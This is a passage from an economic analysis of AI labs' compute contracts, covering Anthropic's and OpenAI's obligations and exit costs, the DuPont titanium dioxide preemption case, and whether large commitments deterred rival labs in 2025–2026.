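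A contract may not add to the world's compute. If chip factories are already at full capacity, a lab that orders more chips for next year mostly takes them from other buyers. Orders for later years are more likely to add compute, because suppliers have time to build, as TensorWave plans to do for OpenAI. Even then, some of the new capacity may only replace what other customers would have ordered.

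A lab's speed also increases less than proportionally with its compute. Gan assumes that a lab has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace. By the paper's formulas, doubling every lab's compute from the start, with half still going to research, would shorten the takeoff period from 18 months to a little over 14. The chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to somewhat more than 81%, a substantial increase but much smaller than the difference between racing and following a common rule.

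If the labs could also change how they divide their compute, the same equations imply that the extra capacity would not change their speed. Each lab in the model already has more compute than it wants to spend on research, because even a racing lab would find going faster too dangerous. With twice the compute, it would cut its research share from 50% to 25%, do the same amount of research, and use the rest to serve customers. More capacity speeds up the race only if labs are short of compute for research.

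Labs are probably short of compute. Anthropic had trouble serving its customers in early 2026, and Amodei has said that research gets whatever compute customers don't use. A lab in that position would very likely do more research if it had more capacity. This makes it plausible that the contracts speed up the race, but the strength of the case depends on how labs divide their compute, which outsiders mostly can't see.

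### Whether visible capacity could calm the race

Defenders of the contracts can reply that a secure supply gives a lab less reason to panic. Much of the urgency in Cahn's account comes from the fear that someone else will take the land and power first. A lab that has contracted for enough electricity until 2030 can pass up the next site. But its security may make other companies less secure. Cahn describes "a sense of desperation" among companies smaller than the cloud giants. These smaller companies worry that they will never get another chance if they don't buy now.

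Public contracts might also make it easier to check whether firms are keeping an agreement to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version of their model in which a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys it. If safety advances at half of top speed and deployment comes six months after development, a firm that breaks an agreement can build a lead equal to three months of top-speed progress before anyone notices. When the danger is moderate, a long enough delay makes cooperation impossible. They suggest that labs could benefit from letting outside evaluators watch their internal research.

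A contract reveals much less than an evaluator inside the lab would. It shows roughly how much compute the lab will have, but the lab could secretly move that compute from serving customers to research without changing the contract.

Better information can also make the race more dangerous, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model it usually does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found a more complicated pattern when firms suspect that their rival might never stop. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a reasonable rival will soon follow. But it also makes it less risky to keep going until the rival has stopped, which can ruin an agreement to stop together. In an example with very little trust, the firms can agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race until disaster.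 One firm's decision to stop becomes a reliable way to end the race only when news arrives even faster.

Contracts would be most useful for checking an agreement that limited total compute, because inspectors could compare a lab's orders with its data centers. But labs have already signed contracts for capacity years ahead. If the limit were lower than their orders, they might still owe their suppliers for compute they had promised not to use.

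## How costly it is for a lab to walk away

A lab that agreed to limit its compute would owe its suppliers only what its contracts require, and sceptics think that is often very little. They argue that many compute commitments barely bind the labs that make them, because labs have announced enormous plans and later shrunk them without compensating anyone. Most of their evidence concerns OpenAI.

### OpenAI's changing totals

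In November 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later the company told investors its target was about $600 billion by 2030. In July 2026 a presentation OpenAI prepared for a computing deal put the figure at about $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

| Date | Total | Period | Average per year |
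|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about $1.4 trillion | eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | to 2030 (counted here from 2026) | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | about $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion |

OpenAI's July plan called for almost the same average spending per year as its original plan. Going by the totals alone, OpenAI gave up more than half of its plans and then restored a third of what it had cut, but those totals cover different periods. They may also count different things. Stan warns that the February figure was for compute, while the July figure was for computing power and infrastructure.

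The sceptics are still right that the targets didn't bind OpenAI, which raised its total by 43% in five months, but their point doesn't carry over to its contracts. Bernstein estimates that OpenAI would spend $614 billion by 2030 if every contract ran to plan, which is very close to the February target. OpenAI may therefore have arrived at that lower figure without cancelling any contract, just by leaving out chips it had planned for but never firmly ordered.

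Nvidia's investment in OpenAI shrank as well. The companies' September 2025 letter of intent was for up to $100 billion, but in early 2026 Nvidia bought $30 billion of OpenAI's equity instead. The letter didn't bind either company, so Nvidia could drop the other $70 billion without breaking a contract.

### What Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the machines

When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, its prospectus listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The firmest part is the minimum spending it has promised to three cloud companies. Google's minimum is the largest at $121.3 billion, followed by Amazon's at $110.0 billion and Microsoft's at $44.9 billion. Together these minimums come to $276.2 billion, or about 31% of the total.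 In a November 10 filing, Anthropic also reported roughly $10 billion of new commitments to Microsoft and Google over the previous month, according to a Chinese-language report, 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026). The minimums may already include some of that amount.

Anthropic can't escape these minimums by using less compute. If its spending with Google or Amazon falls short, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. It can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, as Zinner explains. Under the Microsoft contract, Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. That could be useful, because Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late, according to Sean.

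If Anthropic stopped using these suppliers altogether, it would still owe them an average of about $34 billion a year, or half its revenue at the third quarter's pace. Its directors could decide that this was worth it, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public mission (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

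Leaving could also cost Anthropic some of its funding. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets revenue targets and conditions in certain compute agreements. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps, each of which depends on a compute milestone. If Anthropic stopped expanding, it might never receive much of this money.

### The easier exits

Some of Anthropic's other large agreements would be far cheaper to leave. In May 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the two companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026.

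Neither company can cancel until fixed periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice. Leaving would cost Anthropic about three months' rent, or $9.3 billion, which is less than 8% of the headline value.

Because of the 90-day clause, the contract will last only while its price suits both sides. If rents fall sharply, Anthropic can leave or ask for a discount, and if they rise, SpaceX can find a customer who pays more or use the chips for its own AI models. In the filing that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX describes training its Grok 5 model at one of the sites where it rents capacity to Anthropic.

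Anthropic has the right to cancel a $34.9 billion agreement with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, because Lambda didn't finish a data center on time, but Anthropic has said it has no present intention of doing so. It probably needs the machines. The technology analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. In a weaker market, Anthropic could use the same right to drop the deal or demand a lower price.

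Anthropic's deal with the British cloud company Nscale might fall through without Anthropic doing anything. In August, Anthropic agreed to pay about $45 billion to rent capacity at Nscale's West Virginia campus for six years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). But as of November, up to $44.6 billion of this depended on financing that nobody had yet found. If lenders refuse, Nscale can't deliver and Anthropic won't have to pay.

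Borrowing has become harder for such companies. Patience notes that unsecured bonds issued by CoreWeave, one of the largest specialist AI cloud companies, yield around 15%. Nvidia, which has supported many of these companies, said in November that its help would be "disciplined and selective" and would come only after a company had its own financing and working capacity.

| Anthropic's agreement | Face value | How Anthropic could leave | Cost of leaving |
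|---|---|---|---|
| Google cloud | at least $121.3 billion | Serious breach by Google | High |
| Amazon cloud | at least $110.0 billion | Serious breach by Amazon | High |
| Microsoft cloud | at least $44.9 billion | Serious breach, or late delivery of part of the capacity | High once delivered |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice from early 2027 | About three months' rent |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Already has the right to cancel | Low |
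| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | Nscale fails to find financing | Low until it does |

The last three agreements have a combined face value of $200 billion, but Anthropic might pay only a small part of it. So the sceptics are partly right about Anthropic too, but their argument doesn't apply to the $276.2 billion of cloud minimums.

Data center leases last longest. Anthropic's lease with the developer TeraWulf covers about 401 megawatts in Kentucky for twenty years, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. TeraWulf has to deliver the space in 2027 and 2028. Much of Anthropic's total consists of leases like this one that haven't started yet. Until a landlord finishes the building, it may run late and give the tenant a way out, as Lambda did.

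### What outsiders don't know about OpenAI's contracts

We can't draw up a similar table for OpenAI. Its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon have a combined face value of almost $700 billion, but the public doesn't know how much of this OpenAI must pay if it uses less, or what it would owe for cancelling. A supplier that spends tens of billions of dollars on buildings for one customer has every reason to insist on a minimum payment, so we can't assume, as sceptics tend to, that these contracts are as loose as the letter of intent with Nvidia. Microsoft got a minimum from Anthropic and may well have asked OpenAI for one. But OpenAI was a much bigger customer and may have won better terms. Until somebody publishes the contracts, we shouldn't assume that they are either firm or soft.

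Even a firm contract is worth little to a supplier if the customer can't pay. In the July presentation, OpenAI expected its revenue to grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, but still to spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in over that period. Its suppliers are therefore relying on very fast growth and continued funding from investors.

At least one supplier has wanted more reassurance. According to The Information, Broadcom would provide $18 billion to finance the production of chips for OpenAI only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40% of them. Broadcom seems to have doubted that OpenAI could pay for all the chips, or at least to have preferred a customer with safer finances.

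### Reselling the capacity or renegotiating the price

A lab that can't cancel may still recover much of the money by renting its capacity to somebody else. In 2026, a lab with an old five-year contract might even have made a profit by subletting spare capacity, since short-term capacity could cost more than twice as much as capacity under a five-year contract.

Cloud contracts may restrict subletting, so the lab might need its supplier's permission to sublet. If the supplier refused, the lab could cut the price of its own models and sell more of their output, but it would then be using the compute rather than walking away from it.

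As chips age, subletting them covers a smaller share of what a lab still owes. Suppose a lab pays a fixed $10 billion a year for five years for a set of chips, and their market rent starts at the same level but falls by a quarter each year. If the lab sublets after one year, it still owes $40 billion and gets back about $20.5 billion. If it sublets after three years, it owes $20 billion and gets back about $7.4 billion. Waiting reduces the shortfall from about $19.5 billion to $12.6 billion, but raises it from about 49% to 63% of what the lab still owes.

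The lab can also ask its supplier for a lower price. Suppose it owes $10 billion a year but can afford only $7 billion. If the supplier insists on the full amount, the lab fails and the supplier has to rent the machines to others for $4 billion. Both are better off with any price between $4 billion and $7 billion, so the supplier will probably accept less.

Claiming it can't pay helps a lab only if the supplier believes the lab might fail. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, by Sean's count, and its share sale in November raised about $81.3 billion. Together, these are roughly three times the $70.7 billion it owes over the following year. Anthropic can't credibly claim that it is unable to pay, so raising money has made its contracts more binding.

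Anthropic could still get some leniency from suppliers that own its shares. Amazon's stake is close to its agreed cap of 12%. At Patience's listing valuation of nearly $1.5 trillion, a 12% stake would be worth about $180 billion, more than Anthropic's entire minimum commitment to Amazon. Anthropic also accounts for about 19% of Amazon's cloud backlog, so Amazon would be foolish to ruin it over one year's payment. If the AI market collapsed, though, the stake would be worth far less, and Amazon might care more about collecting what it could.

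### Who loses if a lab goes bankrupt

Under US bankruptcy law, a reorganizing company can reject contracts it no longer wants. The supplier can then claim damages, but it usually has to share whatever money is left with other unsecured creditors. The law also caps a landlord's claim for future rent at one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to three years' rent. A landlord with a new twenty-year lease could therefore claim at most three years' rent, and might receive less.

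Bankruptcy limits what a lab can lose by walking away from a compute contract, and whoever paid for the chips and buildings bears the rest of the loss. Because of this limit, a huge contract can be a weak signal of the lab's quality. A healthy lab wouldn't choose bankruptcy to escape a contract, because its shareholders would usually lose everything.

Apollo and Blackstone's $36 billion plan to finance TPU chips for Anthropic illustrates who would bear these losses. A separate company would own the chips and, according to Augment, borrow in three layers: $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes. If the chips turned out to be worth less than expected, Broadcom would cover some or all of the loss on the senior layers. As of June 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

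Suppose Anthropic failed soon after the deal closed, and the company that owned the chips could recover only $20 billion by selling them and collecting unpaid rent. It would be $15.5 billion short of repaying its debt. If the B notes rank last, as their name suggests, their holders would lose the first $4.5 billion. Broadcom would bear the other $11 billion if its support covered all of it. Otherwise, the holders of the A notes would bear part of it.

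However, none of this makes it cheaper for Anthropic to leave while it is solvent, because it still owes the rent and its landlord can sue. The arrangement only determines who else loses money if Anthropic can't pay.

Broadcom also takes a risk by accepting notes instead of cash for Anthropic's rent on other chips. According to Rijo, the notes usually carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period. With interest compounding quarterly, a billion dollars of postponed rent would grow in five years to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. Postponing rent reduces what Anthropic pays now, but it leaves Anthropic owing more if it later wants to walk away, and Broadcom losing more if Anthropic fails.

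Other big companies have taken on similar risks. Nvidia backs Lambda, supplies the chips for Lambda's deal with Anthropic and holds the lease on the data center in Texas, according to PYMNTS. If Anthropic cancelled, Nvidia would still hold the lease and need another customer for the building. Anthropic also asked Google in June to guarantee its rent on several data centers, according to Yellow's *Anthropic Seeks Google's Backing For Data Center Leases Before Wall Street Debut*. A guarantee would protect the landlords, but it wouldn't free Anthropic from its leases, because Google could normally demand back whatever it paid. It would also give Google another reason to keep Anthropic in business.

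### How the cost of leaving depends on the market

The Google and Amazon minimums now pass the test of being costly to reverse, as does the Microsoft minimum for any capacity Microsoft has delivered. Long data center leases probably pass too once the landlord has delivered the building. The SpaceX agreement will mostly fail the test from early 2027, and the Lambda and Nscale agreements already do. OpenAI is bound to buy the first gigawatt of AMD chips, but there isn't enough public information to classify most of its other commitments.

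Even a contract with no exit clause is costly to leave only when market rents are below the contract price. Suppose a lab owes $40 billion over the next four years, can freely sublet the capacity, and can lose $25 billion before going bankrupt.

| Market rent compared with the contract | Income from subletting | Loss to the lab | Loss to suppliers and lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% higher | $60 billion | None (it gains $20 billion) | None |
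| The same | $40 billion | None | None |
| 40% lower | $24 billion | $16 billion | None |
| 80% lower | $8 billion | $25 billion | $7 billion |

When compute is scarce, the lab can leave the contract without losing anything. This also makes the contract a poor deterrent to rivals, because deterrence can fail if a firm can recover even a modest share of its costs. As compute rents fall, the contract binds the lab more tightly. If they fall far enough, the lab runs out of money, and its suppliers have to absorb the remaining losses or renegotiate.

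Anthropic's cloud minimums may never force it to buy more compute than it needs. Even on the slower growth path that Cape Fear Advisors projected, it would need about $41 billion of compute over the next year, more than the $34 billion a year it has promised to the three cloud companies. The minimums alone would become a financial strain only if demand were weaker than on that path, although Anthropic has other bills too.

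The cost also depends on how many labs leave at once. If Anthropic alone slowed down while compute was scarce, it could probably find a tenant for its capacity easily. The obvious tenant would be a competitor such as OpenAI, so Anthropic would avoid a loss by handing its compute to a rival. If both labs cut back together, they would struggle to find tenants, because together they hold most of the signed contracts for AI compute, by AIStockWire's count. Rents would probably collapse, and contracts that either lab could have left cheaply on its own would become very expensive for both to leave. An agreement to limit compute would therefore be much easier to keep if suppliers agreed in advance to reduce or postpone the labs' payments.

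## Whether large commitments deterred rivals in older industries

Anthropic's largest cloud contracts would be very expensive to leave in a weak market, so its competitors have good reason to believe it will use that capacity. They could respond by building less or by building more. Chemical companies faced a similar choice for decades, because they had to pay for enormous plants years before they knew how much they would sell. Economists found that one company's expansion made others hold back, but only for a while. In the best-known case where expansion deterred rivals, the company that expanded also had much lower costs than they did.

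### DuPont and titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is the white pigment in paint, paper and plastics. In 1972 DuPont had about 30% of the American market and decided to build enough capacity to serve most of the growth in demand until the mid-1980s. Economists still use the plan as an example of preemption, and *Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry* (Ghemawat, 1984) covers the industry.

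We know a lot about the plan because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, accused DuPont in 1978 of trying to monopolize the market. *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1980) reproduces long passages from DuPont's internal documents.

DuPont had an advantage because it had learned to make pigment by using chlorine on ilmenite, a cheap ore. It finished its first plant using this process in 1948 and needed about four more years to make it work commercially. Its competitors either treated ilmenite with sulfuric acid, which left a lot of polluting waste, or used chlorine on a purer ore called rutile. All the methods cost about the same until around 1970, when the price of rutile jumped and new environmental rules made the acid process more expensive. DuPont could then make a pound of pigment for about 16 cents, while its competitors paid about 21. DuPont thought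 its competitors would need five to ten years to come close to its costs.

DuPont expected American demand to grow from 713,000 tons in 1971 to between 1.0 and 1.1 million tons in 1980, about 4% to 5% a year. It hoped to have 56% of the market by then and perhaps 65% by 1985. It planned to enlarge its existing plants and add a new one, which it eventually built at De Lisle, Mississippi. The commissioners' figures imply that DuPont would have left other producers very little of the growth in demand.

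| Plans and forecasts for 1972–1980 | Thousand tons a year |
|---|---|
| Expected growth in demand | 330 |
| Expected net loss of competitors' capacity | about 60 |
| Gap to fill | about 390 |
| DuPont's additions at three existing plants | 245 |
| DuPont's first production line at De Lisle | 130 |
| Left for all other producers | about 15 |

DuPont later raised the planned capacity of De Lisle to 150,000 tons. The teaching slides *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry* put the whole industry's capacity at about 770,000 tons, so this one plant would add nearly a fifth. They also put the elasticity of demand at −0.3, which means the industry would have had to cut prices by more than a quarter to sell 10% more pigment. A competitor that built its own large plant alongside De Lisle would therefore have risked a collapse in prices that hurt every producer, including itself.

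DuPont's pricing also made expansion less attractive. In 1975 its planners wrote that the forecast prices should keep competitors "in business without enough cash to expand". DuPont also refused to license its process to NL Industries, a large competitor. Rosenbaum's *Entry Prevention Through Strategic Capacity Expansion And Pricing* used market and cost data to argue that the low-cost producer could have expanded enough to hold the price at a level that stopped its rivals from expanding. This suggests the strategy was feasible, but not that it was the reason the rivals didn't build.

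### What happened when demand fell short

American consumption of titanium dioxide was about the same in 1977 as in 1972. DuPont delayed the opening of its De Lisle plant from 1977 to 1979 and shelved a second production line there. It had planned to have 51.8% of the market in 1978 but got only 43%. Even so, it had taken enough sales from competitors and importers to sell about 80,000 tons a year more than in 1972.

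No competitor had added new capacity since 1970, but there are simpler explanations for this than preemption. The industry was running at only about 70% of capacity in 1975, so hardly anyone needed a new plant. Two competitors, PPG and NL, had already given up on rutile plants before DuPont adopted its strategy. DuPont estimated in 1972 that it earned a 29% return on its titanium dioxide investment, while NL earned 12% and four other competitors earned between 3% and 8%. Companies earning so little might well have decided against building new plants whatever DuPont did. DuPont itself gave two possible expansions by competitors only a 10% chance each.

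DuPont's managers told their superiors that the De Lisle plant was holding competitors back. When the company reviewed its investments in October 1975, the pigments department argued that any delay would encourage competitors to expand. But its planners had privately thought that a one-year delay probably wouldn't, and that competitors might expand only if DuPont abandoned the plant. The department was competing with other parts of DuPont for money, so it had a reason to exaggerate the threat.

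The half-built plant gave DuPont a reason to finish it. By late 1977 the company had spent or committed $140 million of the $182 million it had authorized. Stopping would have saved little, and the department preferred to finish the plant even if it then had to leave it idle for a time. A competitor watching the construction could reasonably have concluded that DuPont would finish. It is much less clear whether this kept any competitor from building, because weak demand alone may have discouraged them.

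### Why the FTC dismissed the case

An administrative judge dismissed the complaint in 1979, and the commissioners upheld his decision in October 1980. They accepted that DuPont had considered how its plans would affect competitors and had wanted its prices to leave them short of money to expand. They still found its conduct reasonable, because its forecast had been sensible at the time, the new plant was no larger than efficient production required, and nobody had shown that DuPont sold below cost. They also found that it had no duty to share its technology.

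The FTC's lawyers argued that DuPont's expansion plan made sense only if it led to a monopoly. The commissioners disagreed, because a company with such low costs and a growing market would have wanted to expand anyway. They also decided that Spence's idle-capacity theory didn't fit, because DuPont had built to meet expected demand.

The FTC was deciding whether DuPont had broken the law, so we can't conclude from its ruling whether the expansion deterred anyone. But the case shows how hard it is to separate strategy from ordinary investment. To apply Fudenberg and Tirole's test, we would need to know how much DuPont would have built if its competitors couldn't see the expansion. The commissioners had years of confidential memos and still found that most of what DuPont did fitted both strategic and ordinary business motives. Outsiders trying to infer a strategy from a redacted compute contract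 have far less evidence.

The commissioners contrasted DuPont with the aluminum producer Alcoa, which lost a monopoly case in 1945. Alcoa had about 90% of its market and repeatedly added capacity ahead of demand, so competitors never found a profitable opportunity to grow. One big plant wouldn't have been enough, because the market was growing. A lab that wanted to copy Alcoa would have to keep buying compute ahead of demand, and it would start with a much smaller market share than Alcoa had.

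### What chemical companies usually did

Economists remember DuPont's expansion because it was dramatic, which makes it a poor guide to what normally happens. Gilbert and Lieberman (1987) looked for a general pattern in 24 chemical products in *Investment and Coordination in Oligopolistic Industries*. They found that when one firm invested, its rivals temporarily became less likely to expand, but the firm that moved first made no lasting gain in market share.

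They concluded that preemption mostly helped firms take turns. When one company built first, it could expect fewer competitors to build at the same time, which made excess plants less likely, and the others built later. Large firms tended to keep their market share, while smaller ones tended to invest at the same time as their rivals. So even where one firm's investment clearly affects the others, a rival that holds off may be waiting for its turn rather than giving up.

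If the same pattern holds in AI, a large contract might lead a competitor to postpone its own. The delay could matter a lot at a critical moment, but it wouldn't make the competitor permanently smaller. Labs also have less reason to take turns while compute is scarce, because they worry more about having too little than about building too much.

In *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (1987), Lieberman tested the idle-factory theory more directly with data on 38 chemical products, using statistical models of when firms invested and examining particular cases. He found that established firms rarely built excess capacity to keep others out. Newcomers and established firms generally invested in similar ways, which we wouldn't expect if established firms were investing to protect their position.

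Established firms did sometimes react strongly after a newcomer arrived. *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1987), a study of 39 chemical products, found that incumbents in highly concentrated industries invested faster after a newcomer entered, but cut back to make room when another incumbent expanded. In less concentrated industries, their responses to newcomers and to other incumbents differed less.

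This result partly supports the preemption view, because a newcomer that expects such a reaction might stay away. But the established firms were reacting to newcomers that had entered anyway. If the leading AI labs behaved the same way, they would fight start-ups while making room for one another, and a start-up would have more to fear from the labs' contracts than Google or Meta would.

### Looking for the rivals who stayed away

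In all these studies, economists may miss successful deterrence, because a company that considers building a plant and then drops the idea usually leaves no evidence. Researchers have tried to address this by studying industries in which they can tell where a rival might have entered.

*Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* (Shilong Sun et al., Compass Lexecon, 2026) examines preemption among American drive-in theaters, which spread rapidly between 1945 and 1957. It finds that early preemptive entry was most likely in middle-sized markets. If theater owners had cared only about demand, early openings would be expected to become steadily more likely as towns got larger. The pattern makes sense if owners were trying to keep rivals out. An early opening can make the difference only in a middle-sized market, because a very small town has no room for a second theater anyway, and in a big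 city one theater can't stop another from opening.

Dixit's model has the same pattern, since building extra capacity to keep a rival out is profitable only when entry costs are in the middle range. AI looks much more like the big city, because demand is large and growing so fast that no single contract could fill the market.

Casinos provide stronger evidence for deterrence. Cookson (2018), in *Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence*, used records of planned American casinos, so he could observe potential rivals before they opened. He found that established casinos expanded when someone planned to open nearby, and that this helped keep competitors out. But casinos compete for customers in a particular area, where a single expansion can come close to meeting demand, whereas an AI lab sells to customers around the world.

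### Announcements and what became of them

Companies often announce new capacity long before they pay for it. DuPont announced the plant at De Lisle in November 1973 but didn't approve any money for it until the following July, when it approved only $8 million of the estimated $165 million cost.

Kerr-McGee, then one of DuPont's smaller competitors, doesn't seem to have been much deterred. In May 1974, six months after DuPont's announcement, it announced a pigment plant of its own, which it postponed indefinitely in October 1975 after demand slumped. DuPont expected Kerr-McGee's decision to depend largely on how quickly its customers recovered, but thought visible work at De Lisle could also have some influence.

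| Announced project | Planned capacity (tons a year) | What had happened by August 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont, pigment plant at De Lisle | 130,000, later 150,000 | DuPont was building it about two years late |
| Kerr-McGee, pigment plant | 50,000 | Kerr-McGee had not started construction |
| Kerr-McGee, ore-processing plant | 100,000 | Kerr-McGee opened it, then closed it in 1978 |
| NL, pigment plant | 100,000 | NL had not started construction |

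The FTC's lawyers accused DuPont of exaggerating its plans to scare competitors. In a July 1974 press release, DuPont referred to a "detailed design", but elsewhere it described the same spending as paying for a preliminary engineering study. The commissioners thought experienced managers wouldn't be fooled, because DuPont had also published the amount. They accepted that DuPont needed to warn the local community and reassure customers, who had struggled to get enough pigment during the 1973–74 shortage.

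Those customers made the announcement harder to withdraw. DuPont's planners warned that if the company cancelled De Lisle, it would get "an image of having forestalled competitive expansions on a false premise" and become its customers' least favored supplier. An announcement can therefore commit a company to some degree, because the company can lose business by breaking its word. But the penalty depends on how many customers have planned around the promise. OpenAI has changed its spending targets by hundreds of billions of dollars within months, so competitors have little reason to take any one target literally.

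*Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (Christensen and Caves, 1997) examined why companies completed some announced expansions and abandoned others. A competitor's announcement affected this decision differently depending on how concentrated the market was, so we can't assume that announcing first will make a lab's rivals withdraw.

### How AI compute compares

These cases and the theory behind them suggest that early capacity is most likely to deter rivals under five conditions. DuPont met all of them to some extent.

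| Condition | Titanium dioxide in the 1970s | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| The leader has lower costs | About 16 cents a pound against 21 | Later buyers often get better chips for their money |
| The market grows slowly | 4% to 5% a year expected, almost none at first | Sales at leading labs have multiplied within a year |
| Capacity comes in large pieces | One plant added nearly a fifth to the industry | Developers build large sites in stages |
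| Capacity lasts | DuPont depreciated its new plant over 13 years | Five or six years for servers, much longer for buildings and power |
| There are few competitors | Five other American producers | About half a dozen leading labs |

The difference in costs probably matters most. DuPont could expand profitably at prices too low to give its competitors much reason to build, and it expected to keep this advantage for years. A lab that buys chips early tends to have higher costs than later buyers, because newer chips are better, although a cheap long-term contract can protect it for a time. Google might also have cheaper compute than its rivals because it designs its own chips, but it rents them to Anthropic, whereas DuPont refused to share its process with competitors.

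Growth makes deterrence much harder as well. DuPont expected to need a little over three years to fill its De Lisle plant, even with demand growing well. If demand for compute doubled every year, the market would absorb an addition of the same relative size in about three months, so a competitor that missed one opportunity would soon get another.

Data center sites are enormous, but a single stage is small compared with the capacity the labs plan to use. The first stage of OpenAI's Ohio campus would add less than 5% to the combined capacity that OpenAI has forecast for itself and Anthropic at the end of 2027. Even adding capacity in large units doesn't guarantee that a firm will deter its rivals. *Real Options, Preemption, and the Dynamics of Industry Investments* models two firms whose units of capacity are costly, durable and large relative to the market. The firms race to invest first,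 but the winner gains no lasting advantage, and both are active once the market has grown enough.

Like the titanium dioxide industry, AI has few serious competitors, but the AI companies are less likely to give up. DuPont's competitors were large corporations that could have paid for new plants, but they earned too little from pigment to make building them attractive. Google and Meta can also afford to build, and they seem to consider AI central to their future. Investors have given the independent labs enormous sums too.

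A more basic difference is that a lab can use extra compute to develop a better model, while a bigger titanium dioxide plant mostly makes more of the same fairly standard pigment. Capacity could therefore give a lab an advantage that DuPont never had. But a lab with less compute can still win customers if it uses that compute well, as Anthropic did in early 2026. We can't tell from the evidence on chemicals which effect is stronger.

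Power plants fit these conditions better than chips do because they last longer and come in large units. A lab that pays for a new power plant may leave its competitors no worse off, but a lab that takes over existing orders for generators, as Anthropic did in Texas, can make other buyers wait. If the chemical industry is a good guide, a lab should expect no more than that delay.

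## How rival AI companies responded in 2025 and 2026

Between January 2025 and November 2026, most leading AI labs signed more compute contracts after a competitor signed a large one. It is hard to find a lab that bought less or delayed buying. If large contracts made rivals hesitate, at least one lab should have done so. The labs may have been matching one another, but demand was rising for all of them, which would have produced much the same sequence.

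| Date | Move | What rivals did around then or soon after |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI and partners announce Stargate | Microsoft drops some planned data centers, and Google and Meta take part of the space |
| September–November 2025 | OpenAI signs with Oracle, AMD, Microsoft and Amazon | Anthropic signs with Google, Fluidstack and Microsoft |
| April 2026 | Anthropic enlarges its Google and Amazon deals | OpenAI raises its spending plan by July |
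| May 2026 | Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 | SpaceX keeps building and rents Anthropic more |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI raises its plan and pursues huge sites in Georgia and Ohio | Anthropic signs with AMD, Volta, Lambda and Nscale |

### Microsoft's retreat and return

Microsoft's behavior in early 2025 looks most like a rival holding back. A month after the Stargate announcement, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled data center leases for a couple of hundred megawatts. In March they said it had abandoned about 2 gigawatts of projects in the US and Europe over the previous six months.

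The six months before March began in September 2024, so some of these decisions probably came before the Stargate announcement. TD Cowen's main explanation was that Microsoft had chosen not to support more of OpenAI's training. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until the day of the announcement, when it accepted a right of first refusal instead. It needed fewer data centers partly because its biggest AI customer was taking work elsewhere. This is different from a competitor pulling back because it thought the market had become too crowded.

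Microsoft's retreat didn't reduce the industry's capacity by much. According to TD Cowen, Google took over some of the space abroad and Meta took over some in the US. By autumn Microsoft was short of capacity again and was renting from smaller cloud companies, including Nebius, with which it signed a $17.4 billion contract in September. Chemical companies also often put off building a plant and then built it later.

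### Contracts signed within weeks of each other

OpenAI's contracts from autumn 2025 are the best place to look for signs that AI companies matched each other's compute commitments. Its contract with Oracle is worth $60 billion a year for five years from 2027, according to the investor Tunguz, and it signed its first big contract with Amazon on November 3. In the same weeks, Anthropic agreed to take more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, announced a $50 billion building program with the data center company Fluidstack, and committed at least $30 billion to Microsoft's Azure cloud.

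Deals this large usually take months to negotiate, so Anthropic had probably started on some of them before OpenAI announced anything, though the timing suggests a response. Anthropic also doesn't appear to have matched OpenAI's spending. Parekh reports that around the end of 2025 Anthropic told investors it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029, or about $45 billion a year. That is roughly a quarter of the annual average in Altman's $1.4 trillion plan.

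The Azure deal also counts against the view that OpenAI was cornering supply, because Microsoft is OpenAI's oldest and largest backer. Conversely, Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, invested $50 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, as OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced. OpenAI's list of partners that spring, in Converge Digest (2026), included five cloud companies, four of which (Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave) also supply Anthropic.

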